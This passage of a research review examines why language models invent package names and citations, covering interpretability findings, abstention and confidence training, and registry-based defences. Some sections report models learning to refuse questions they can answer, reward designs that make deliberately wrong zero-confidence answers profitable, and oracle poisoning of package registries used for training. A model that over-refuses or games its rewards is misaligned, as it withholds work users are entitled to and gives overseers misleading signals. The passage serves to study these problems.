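The features also seem to affect how the model retrieves facts. To answer a question about a player, parts of the model called attention heads copy information from the player's name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduction was significantly larger than the reduction from nine of ten random features, and in Llama it was significantly larger than from all ten. In the larger Gemma, it was larger than from only one of the ten, although the second-best unknown-name feature did much better.

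The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B a yes-or-no question: was it sure that it knew a particular player, film, city or song? The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so its answers did not reflect the internal signal that a name was unfamiliar.

### Familiar is not the same as real

Ferrando and colleagues also checked the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The table shows how often each feature was active.

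| Model | Unknown-name feature | Known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but a warning system based only on the unknown-name feature would have missed nearly half of the titles in the two Gemma models. Some titles may have seemed familiar because older songs or other text contained the same words.

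All these songs exist, and so do the thousands of players, films, cities and songs that the researchers used to find the features, since those came from Wikidata. A feature selected in this way can't separate a new or obscure song from an invented one. If a coding assistant flagged every package that activated such a feature as possibly invented, it would probably flag many little-used packages that exist.

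A model could also make the opposite mistake and recognise the name of a tool that doesn't exist. Hundreds of code repositories contained the invented name react-codeshift before anyone registered it, and a model trained on them could come to recognise the name.

The features might instead respond to how predictable the words are, since the last word of a famous film's title is usually easier to guess from the words before it than the last word of an invented one. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text. They found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the probability of each token, and concluded that predictability can't explain the features.

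That test is weak for rarely active features. A feature that is active on fewer than one token in a hundred will show only a small correlation with predictability, even if the two are closely related. The known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067. If the feature were simply on or off, this would mean that the tokens that activated it were almost one standard deviation more predictable than the rest. The unknown-name feature had a correlation of zero, so the objection applies mainly to the known-name feature.

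The experiments also cover few models and few kinds of name. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the interventions were only in English.

### How a familiar author led to a false citation

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a related method to trace what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it did not recognise. When they gave it the name in plain text to continue, without chat formatting, it wrote that Batkin played pickleball. In a chat, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definite record of such a person.

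The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that chat formatting alone seemed to activate. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them and also appeared to be active by default when a name came up, so declining was the model's starting point. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated others associated with known names and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

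To test this account, the researchers boosted the known-answer features while asking about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features while asking about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a word that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". However, boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

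The researchers then looked at an error the model made without steering. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers. Some of the features that had been active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and these shared features suppressed the features for declining. When the researchers turned the shared features down far enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

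The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall a paper by him. Once recognition had suppressed the refusal, the model still had to supply a title, and a well-known paper from his field was a plausible one. Recognition without recall could help explain citations with the right first author and invented coauthors, since the model may recognise the paper without having stored all the coauthors' names. But the detailed evidence comes from one question, and Anthropic chose to present cases where its method worked.

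### What this could mean for packages

None of these experiments used package names, so extending their findings to software is an inference. A programmer might ask for a package that works with OpenTelemetry, a project that appears often in a coding model's training data. If the project's name activates features for familiar things, these could suppress any tendency to decline. The model would then generate a plausible package name that follows the project's naming pattern. The nonexistent `@opentelemetry/auto` in Churilov's study could have arisen this way. Researchers could test this by turning down those features and checking whether the model stops inventing packages.

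The signal may also come later for volunteered names than for planted ones. A planted name is already in the prompt, so features can respond to it before the model starts its answer. A volunteered name isn't there to recognise until the model has written it into the program. An unfamiliar-name feature might respond at that point, but it could help only if the model went back and corrected the name.

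A model can also treat a nonexistent thing as real because its parts are familiar. There is no seahorse emoji, but duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5, Claude and other models responded as if one existed. It quotes two possible explanations from the programmer Theia Vogel. Many people believe the emoji exists, so the models may have learned the claim from training text. Or they may have generalised from the many other sea animals that have emoji.

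Brian Huang, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, describes what happens when a model tries to produce a seahorse emoji. The model builds an internal state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", and its final layer matches that state against possible outputs. Since no seahorse emoji exists, the model must output something else, and a user can see the mistake at once. A user can't spot an invented package name this way, because a model can spell out any name from ordinary tokens.

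Newer models may be better at answering whether there is a seahorse emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a small poll by Opper, found that Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly said there isn't one, while Grok 4.20 gave a made-up code for it. One round of answers can't show how often each model gets this right, and Opper did not look inside the models.

### A small model that answers by default

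Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer unless it recognises something, but this may not be typical. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave three small models 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after a knowledge cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. The average probability it assigned to each token was only slightly higher for correct answers (about 0.90) than for other responses (about 0.86), with a large overlap.

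Kazei then tested whether the response could be predicted from the model's internal state just before the first word of the answer. A simple classifier can often predict refusals from that state, but it may only be relying on clues in the question. Qwen refused only questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. Kazei therefore compared the classifier with others that were given only the question and basic information about it, such as its subject.

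Adding the model's internal state improved the accuracy of predicting whether it would decline or give a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The gain of 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B was too small to distinguish from noise. For Qwen, the internal state improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most 3 points, which was also within the noise.

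Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that partly separated right answers from wrong ones, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They reported no comparison with a classifier given only the question, so some of that score may come from differences in how hard the questions were.

Kazei also steered Qwen with a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind, using steering vectors roughly as large as the model's internal state.

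| Result | Pushed away from refusing | No push | Pushed towards refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that began like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answers that became refusals | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusals that stayed refusals | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answers that stayed correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Pushing the model towards refusing nearly always produced a typical opening, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but the model then usually answered anyway. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by making the model start with those words, without changing its internal state. The direction therefore seems to control mainly how the response begins. Pushing the model the other way turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers, so refusing had not usually replaced a correct answer.

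These results support the earlier finding that a single direction can turn inventions into refusals and back. However, Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for common phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information", so their count could include responses that went on to invent an answer. In Kazei's test of Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push turned 87% of wrong answers into complete refusals. Pushes no larger than the model's internal state did so for 30% to 40%, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions.

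The larger difference from the earlier work is Kazei's conclusion that Qwen answers unless something triggers a refusal, usually a sign that the question is about events after its cutoff. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal is the default. Kazei found features in Qwen that mark an upcoming refusal but none that mark an invention. On the wrong answers, the most distinctive features reflected the topic or wording of the question. The missing invention feature is only weak support for the conclusion, because the autoencoder captured about half of the variation in Qwen's internal states and Kazei searched a single layer. The better evidence is that all 147 refusals followed questions about recent events.

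If this is right, such a model might not challenge a plausible package name, because nothing about the name suggests a recent date. However, Kazei did not test invented names.

Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, using its internal state improved predictions of whether it would be right by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. The improvement was only 5.8 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the gap.

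Kazei suggests that post-training explains the difference between Llama 3 and the other two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no similar step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. The contrast with Gemma is less clear, because Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage from the Gemma 2 report about training data that encourages refusals to reduce hallucination. The model families also differ in many other ways. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train the same base model with and without this step.

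### Asking models about their own inventions

A simpler way to test whether a model can recognise an invented name is to ask it. Spracklen and colleagues collected the names of real and invented Python packages that models had produced while writing code, then asked four models whether each was valid. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B correctly classified more than 75% of the names from their own answers. CodeLlama 7B did worse because it called most names valid.

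So three of the four models could often reject a name they had presented as real, possibly because the question gave them the complete name, while the original task required them to produce it piece by piece. The direct question may also have made them more likely to reject a name, as it may with planted names.

Spracklen and colleagues suggest that models have some implicit understanding of their own patterns of invention, but their results don't show that models have any special insight into the names they invent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 for both precision and recall on its own names, and 0.91 for both on names from other models. DeepSeek did about equally well on the two sets, and only GPT-3.5 was clearly better on its own. The models were probably drawing on general knowledge of which packages exist.

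The researchers then used the same question as a safeguard. After a model named packages, they asked it whether those packages were valid. If it rejected any, it answered again without them, for up to five rounds. The share of named packages that were invented fell from 16.1% to 13.0% for DeepSeek and from 26.3% to 25.5% for CodeLlama.

CodeLlama improved only slightly because it rarely rejected a name. DeepSeek's small improvement is more surprising. If it caught 80% of its inventions, wrongly rejected 20% of real packages, and replaced every rejected name with one that was no more likely than usual to be invented, its rate would have fallen to about 8% after a single round. The replacements were probably much worse than its usual answers, because a question that leads a model to invent one package is likely to lead it to invent another, even when the model recognises that the first name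 is false.

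## Whether calibration training reduces invention

If a model has some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar, training might teach it to act on that sign. Developers can reward a model for abstaining when it would probably be wrong, or for stating its confidence accurately. Experiments published in 2026 show that both methods can work on trivia, medical, maths and reading questions, but none of the researchers measured how often models invented packages, versions, products or citations. Other researchers have sharply reduced the rate of invented packages, but they did so by training models on which names are valid rather than on when to abstain.

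### Rewarding abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The models tried out answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored -1, and "I don't know" scored 0.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a grader scores them. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a group contains one right answer (scored 1), one abstention (0) and two wrong answers (−1 each). The average is −0.25, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. The training therefore encourages abstention on questions that the model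 gets wrong more often than right.

The researchers also tried a right-or-wrong reward, which deducts a point for an abstention just as it does for a wrong answer. The table shows average results on CRAG and three other question sets when the models had no documents to consult. The abstention column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
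|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Training with the three-valued reward lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and its error rate by 32.6 points. Qwen's accuracy fell by 4.1 points and its error rate by 48.5. The accuracy losses are larger when measured against similar training with the right-or-wrong reward, which targets only accuracy. By that comparison, Llama lost 5.7 points and Qwen lost 10. Both models still got about 40% of the questions they attempted wrong.

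With retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, and its errors fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

The right-or-wrong rows show that ordinary training for correct answers can almost eliminate abstention. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) raised this problem, and Wei and colleagues cite it for the point that right-or-wrong rewards penalise abstention.

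Training can also make a model abstain far too often. Wei and colleagues identified the questions that a model failed on all 256 attempts and trained it to answer "I don't know" to them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model then declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. Training with the three-valued reward instead raised maths accuracy slightly, to 84.6%.

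### How the size of the reward changes the result

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and the researchers varied the reward for "I don't know".

| Reward for abstaining | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
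|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The table only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. With a reward of 0, Qwen's accuracy fell 9.7 points and its error rate barely fell. With a reward of 0.3, its accuracy fell 17.4 points and its error rate fell 17.0 points, which is worthwhile only if errors are harmful. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

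Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can't strengthen a response that the model almost never gives. On maths problems, Granite chose "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases before training. After training with a reward of −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained. The researchers then tried teaching it to abstain on a random 30% of training questions before the reinforcement learning. In the best of these runs, errors fell to 26%, but right answers also fell, to 35%.

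Coding models might have the same difficulty with package names. If a model rarely expressed doubt about a name, the reward would have few examples of doubt to reinforce.

### Why a model can end up refusing everything

Granite abstained on every question when the reward was 0.3. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how this can happen even when a model knows many of the answers.

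Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions right and 70 wrong, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. It scores −40 if it answers everything, 0 if it answers nothing, and 30 if it answers only the questions it knows. Training may not reach that last policy. If the model uses a shared internal signal to decide whether to answer, the points it loses on hard questions make it less willing to answer easy ones too. Its score still rises from −40 towards 0, so a developer watching the score would see steady improvement.

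The model can then get stuck. If p is the probability that it answers a question, each training step changes its tendency to answer in proportion to:

p(1 − p) × (expected gain from answering + pull towards the original model)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore learns almost nothing about the points it could earn by answering. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but this penalty may not prevent the collapse, because the same factor shrinks its effect.

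Che and colleagues tested calibration training on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, using the trivia sets TriviaQA and PopQA. They followed 500 questions that the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge and only stopped giving answers. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability of answering did not collapse. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter version, it also collapsed and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

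In this account, a model collapses only if answering every question scores worse, on average, than abstaining. The results from Jha and colleagues fit this. Without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the medical questions right, for an average score of −0.064. That is lower than the abstention rewards of 0 and 0.3, the two settings in which it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, for an average of 0.35, which is higher than any of the abstention rewards, and it never collapsed.

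It is less clear why the training by Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough for a model to gain reward by answering everything. But without documents, Wei's Qwen model got only 35.3% of the CRAG test questions right even after training for accuracy alone, and with the three-valued reward it still answered about a third of them. Unless the training questions were much easier than the test questions, a model can meet the condition without collapsing.

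The collapse experiments were also somewhat artificial. The researchers chose a mixture of questions that met their condition, and the model had to answer or refuse with its first token. They did not test ordinary refusals written in free text.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can avoid this trap if it always answers during training and states how confident it is. A user or program can later discard answers below a chosen confidence threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this approach. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of questions answered after applying the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test whether the model could state it in words.

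Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, had models state their confidence and compared ways of scoring it. A badly designed reward can make it profitable to answer wrongly on purpose. One family of rewards, for a stated confidence c between 0 and 1, is:

- For a right answer, 1 − k(1 − c)².
- For a wrong answer, −kc².

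k sets how much the confidence matters. If a model has a probability q of being right and reports it honestly, its expected score is q − kq(1 − q). When k is 1, this equals q², so a better chance of being right always raises the expected score. When k is 2, the expected score is negative whenever q is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.12 on average for an honest attempt, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

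The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B on questions about supplied documents, but had removed some of the documents. The table shows the share of right answers at each level of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and confidence, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and confidence, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
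| Confidence only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The reward with k = 1 lowered accuracy by less than one point on these questions, and by about two points at most on DeepMath, a difficult maths set. With k = 2, accuracy on DeepMath fell to almost zero. Some answers at the end of training were only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model had learned to give up on questions it could otherwise sometimes answer, even though these responses look like honest abstention.

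With k = 1, the model's stated confidence on another maths set closely matched its accuracy, while the model trained only for correctness was overconfident. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B gave broadly similar results. Better-stated confidence prevents errors only if someone discards the doubtful answers, but the confidence ratings Sonatype collected from GPT-5 for package versions show that it can help.

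### Whether the training carries over to obscure facts

The evidence closest to invented names comes from He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems and questions about documents, then tested them on obscure facts. A user states a target accuracy in the prompt, such as 80%, and the model decides whether to answer or abstain. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's average abstention rate across eight test sets rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

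Two of the test sets, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified, test facts that the model must recall from memory. For a target p, a right answer scored 1 − p, a wrong answer −p, and an abstention zero. The table shows scores averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%. The stated-confidence method uses the k = 1 reward and discards answers whose stated confidence is below the target.

| Model | Training | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA-Verified |
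|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Right-or-wrong reward | −0.173 | −0.213 |
| Qwen3 4B | Stated confidence | −0.004 | −0.094 |
| Qwen3 4B | Abstention by target | −0.048 | −0.107 |
| Qwen3 30B | Right-or-wrong reward | −0.198 | −0.309 |
| Qwen3 30B | Stated confidence | −0.173 | −0.311 |
| Qwen3 30B | Abstention by target | −0.015 | −0.132 |

Training models to abstain based on a target accuracy scored better than training them with a right-or-wrong reward in all four comparisons, so some of the caution carried over. But every score was below zero, so a model that always abstained would have done better. The 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, but did not fall short on two of the three sets of maths problems.

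Recalling a package name is more like recalling an obscure fact than solving a maths problem. General calibration training might therefore reduce inventions but still leave many, although this is a guess based on related tasks. None of the five studies of abstention or confidence rewards included a nonexistent name in a prompt or counted the names that models produced unprompted.

One result from Wei and colleagues bears fairly closely on whether calibration training reduces invention. They selected difficult questions that almost no training method enabled Llama to answer, and found that training with the three-valued reward led it to abstain on 84.5% of them and answer the rest wrongly. The model had little chance of answering correctly, as with a question about an invented name. But these questions had real answers, and the model lost almost no correct answers by abstaining because the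 researchers had chosen questions that the models failed.

A direct test would run the same planted-name and programming prompts before and after calibration training, along with questions about rare but real names to detect over-refusal. Training may reduce invention less easily in names the model volunteers than in trivia answers. A model can answer a trivia question with "I don't know", but a program may need five packages when the model is unsure about only one. A single reward for the whole response would not identify which name caused the problem.

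Released models also differ in how readily they guess. AA-Omniscience adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero in its 2025 results, so they gave more wrong answers than right ones. In the laboratories' own tests, newer models aren't always more cautious. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. These comparisons can't show how much calibration training helps, because the models may also differ in size, training data and other post-training.

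### Training on which package names are valid

The 2024 study that counted invented packages from 16 models also tried three remedies on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. The first was fine-tuning, or further training, on 560,000 earlier responses with all the inventions removed. For the second, the researchers built a database of 65,000 statements about what popular packages could do and added the five most relevant to each prompt. For the third, they had each model check the package names it had given. The table shows the share of named packages that did not exist.

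| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Package descriptions in the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Model checks its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning worked best but damaged the models' programming ability. On HumanEval, DeepSeek's share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%, probably because the training examples asked for lists of packages, not working programs. Most programmers would not accept losing half of DeepSeek's correct solutions in exchange for fewer invented packages.

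Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, changed much less of the model. They treated the problem as a faulty boundary between valid and invalid names. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B listed real and invented packages in the same answer, so it could name some real packages but couldn't reliably separate them from plausible inventions. Their method finds the five components of the network that most affect whether the model ranks invented names above real ones, and adds small trainable adjustments to them. Training these adjustments makes real names more likely and invented ones less likely, while keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original.

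The researchers applied this to DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 prompts for each edit. They chose prompts where more than half of a model's answers had contained an invented package, so the starting rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The table shows the share of named packages that were invented, averaged over the three models.

| Task | Before editing | After editing |
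|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, prompts used for editing | 44.6% | 9.0% |
| Recommending packages, other prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% |

Liu and colleagues tested whether the benefit transferred to other tasks, and found that it shrank as the task became less like the training. The figures for code are less certain, because they used the unedited model to identify the package each import belonged to. That model could have introduced inventions, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. General programming ability suffered little, with most HumanEval scores changing by no more than two percentage points.

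A model can also have a low invention rate because it doesn't name packages. When Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama on the same prompts, its rate of invented names in install commands fell to zero, but it almost never named a real package either. When they left out the part of their own method that reinforces real names, the share of answers with at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%.

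*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeated process called adaptive unlearning. The model answers a programming request and names the packages it would need, and a program checks each name against a saved copy of PyPI's package list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before. Once a request stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of fresh answers, the model rewords the request and the process continues.

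| Model | Invented share of named packages | Average coding score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% before, 2.6% after | 67.0% before, 68.6% after |
| DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.8% before, 6.1% after | 77.4% before, 73.2% after |

In the smaller model, neither half of the training was enough alone. Reinforcing real names without suppressing invented ones left an invention rate of 12.1%, and suppressing invented names without reinforcing real ones left 12.4%. In the larger model, suppression alone produced nearly all of the reduction, lowering the rate to 7.1%, but the coding score fell much further than with both halves together.

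Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 requests and tested on 40 new ones, but ChatGPT had written the 40 by rewording the original 20. The experiment therefore shows that the improvement holds when requests are reworded, but it doesn't show whether it extends to new programming tasks. Liu and colleagues used different tasks for their test, which may partly explain why their rate on new prompts was higher.

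The changes also extended beyond packages. By a standard measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved, the 7-billion-parameter model changed by 1.42 on questions about packages, 0.99 on general instructions and only 0.08 on code. The coding tests would not detect any harm to its responses to general instructions.

None of these methods teaches a model to abstain. They replace invented names with real ones, and a package counts as valid in the tests if it exists, even if it doesn't do the job. An unrelated package doesn't help someone who asks for a tool that nobody has written. They need to know that the tool doesn't seem to exist.

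Training against a registry also creates a new risk. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developer collects the registry's list, the check will label the name as valid and training will make the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and advise developers to audit the list first. Registrations of invented names were rare in Churilov's study, so few labels would probably change, but a single malicious package could reach many users if the model learned to recommend it. Liu and colleagues count a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. That rule would exclude names that attackers register later, but it would also teach the model to avoid real packages first published after the cutoff.

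## Checking names outside the model

Training changes which names a model is likely to write. A check outside the model doesn't change what the model knows, but it can stop an invented name before anyone installs or cites it. The check can be exact for packages, because a registry can list every package name it contains. Products and papers have no complete list, so people rely on web searches and incomplete databases.

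### Restricting a model to names on a list

The strictest check works while the model is still writing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a program that prevents a model from completing a package name that isn't on a given list. It requires no training, but it does need access to the score the model gives each possible next token, so someone using a chatbot through a website couldn't add it. It works as follows:

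1. A parser follows the model's output. It ignores prose and ordinary code, and turns the restriction on when a line in a code block starts with `pip install`.
2. Before each new token, the program finds the tokens that would keep the unfinished name identical to the beginning of at least one name on the list. A token can contain several characters, so the program tests them in order.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The model then chooses among the remaining tokens as usual.
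4. It allows a space or a new line, which ends the name, only if the name so far is on the list.

Suppose the list contains only numpy, requests and requests-oauthlib. Once the model has written "requests", it can end the name or add a hyphen. After the hyphen, it can only spell out "oauthlib".

Every completed name in an install command must therefore be on the list, even if the model was more likely to write something else. The researchers used the 706,618 names on PyPI as the list and tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the restriction, 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages the models named did not exist, and the restriction reduced this to zero.

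That zero depends on the list. With an out-of-date list, PackMonitor blocks packages published since the list was last updated. It would also block legitimate packages distributed outside PyPI, which Spracklen and colleagues mention as a difficulty for any registry check. The restriction covers only install commands, so a model could still import a nonexistent package or put one in a requirements file.

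Responses slowed modestly, with average times rising by 7% to 28%. The largest increase was 0.58 seconds, for CodeLlama, although the paper's summary gives a range of 0.05 to 0.3 seconds. Most of the work is converting the list into a form that the program can search one character at a time. This took 4.4 seconds for about 700,000 names, but a saved copy of the converted list loaded in less than a tenth of a second. Without the saved copy, responses took about three to six times as long as usual.

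All five models solved the same share of HumanEval problems with and without PackMonitor, whereas DeepSeek solved far fewer after fine-tuning. But HumanEval solutions are Python functions, which contain no install commands, so nothing should have triggered the restriction. The result shows that the parser doesn't interfere with ordinary code, but not whether a program still works after PackMonitor has changed one of its packages.

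When PackMonitor blocks an invented name, the model has to complete a real one instead, and the researchers did not measure whether the replacement suited the task. They report that the models named about as many packages as before. For CodeLlama, however, the number rose from 1,004 to 1,514, a much larger change than removing its 63 invented names would explain. Some of the difference may come from the test, which adapts its requests as it runs.

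*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) gives an example from a similar restriction on library features. The restriction stopped a model from using a parameter that did not exist, but the model still got the answer wrong using only real parameters. Similarly, if a user asked for a tool that nobody has written, a model restricted by PackMonitor would have to name some other package unless it objected before beginning the install command.

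### Defences that influence the choice

Other defences make invented names less likely without ruling them out. Djire and colleagues compared seven of them on the eight small models from their package-recommendation test, using 1,000 requests in each of four languages:

- Retrieval adds information about five registry packages to the prompt, much as the 2024 package study did.
- In self-checking, the model criticises and revises its own answer up to five times.
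- Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.
- Nudging takes tokens from a related model when the main model is unsure.
- Contrastive decoding favours tokens that a stronger model rates more highly than a weaker one does.
- DoLa compares the scores from a model's late and early layers, and ALCD does this only where the model is uncertain.

The table shows the share of named packages that did not exist, as an unweighted average of the rates for all eight models.

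| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Self-checking | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Nudging | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.4% | 24.8% | 33.5% | 36.5% |
| DoLa | 32.3% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% |
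| ALCD | 27.6% | 29.3% | 39.3% | 39.0% |

Retrieval worked best in three languages but made results worse in JavaScript for seven of the eight models. The smallest Gemma model's JavaScript rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or the way they searched it, so the result may not apply to other retrieval systems.

The best defence also depended on the model. Self-checking gave Llama 8B its lowest rate of invented names in all four languages. DoLa's high averages come largely from the two DeepSeek models, for which 54% to 91% of the names were invented. DoLa slightly lowered the rate for Mistral 7B in every language.

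Some defences mainly made the models name fewer packages. In Python, the models named about 80,000 packages without a defence and 17,600 with nudging. The invented share of all the names pooled together fell only from 24.7% to 21.3%, so nudging also removed more than three quarters of the real names. Some of those real packages may have been unnecessary, since Llama 8B normally named about 11 packages per request. Contrastive decoding cut the number of names by 69%, but a slightly larger share of the remaining names was invented.

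The researchers measured usefulness by comparing each answer with the package whose description they had used to write the request, and with similar packages. Greedy decoding scored highest among the methods they rated this way. Across those methods, the answers included the original package only about 23% of the time. This figure understates how useful the answers were, because another package might have worked just as well.

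A defence can also damage the rest of the program. With nudging, 29% of the complete Rust programs written by DeepSeek 6.7B had syntax errors. Self-checking increased the number of both real and invented packages.

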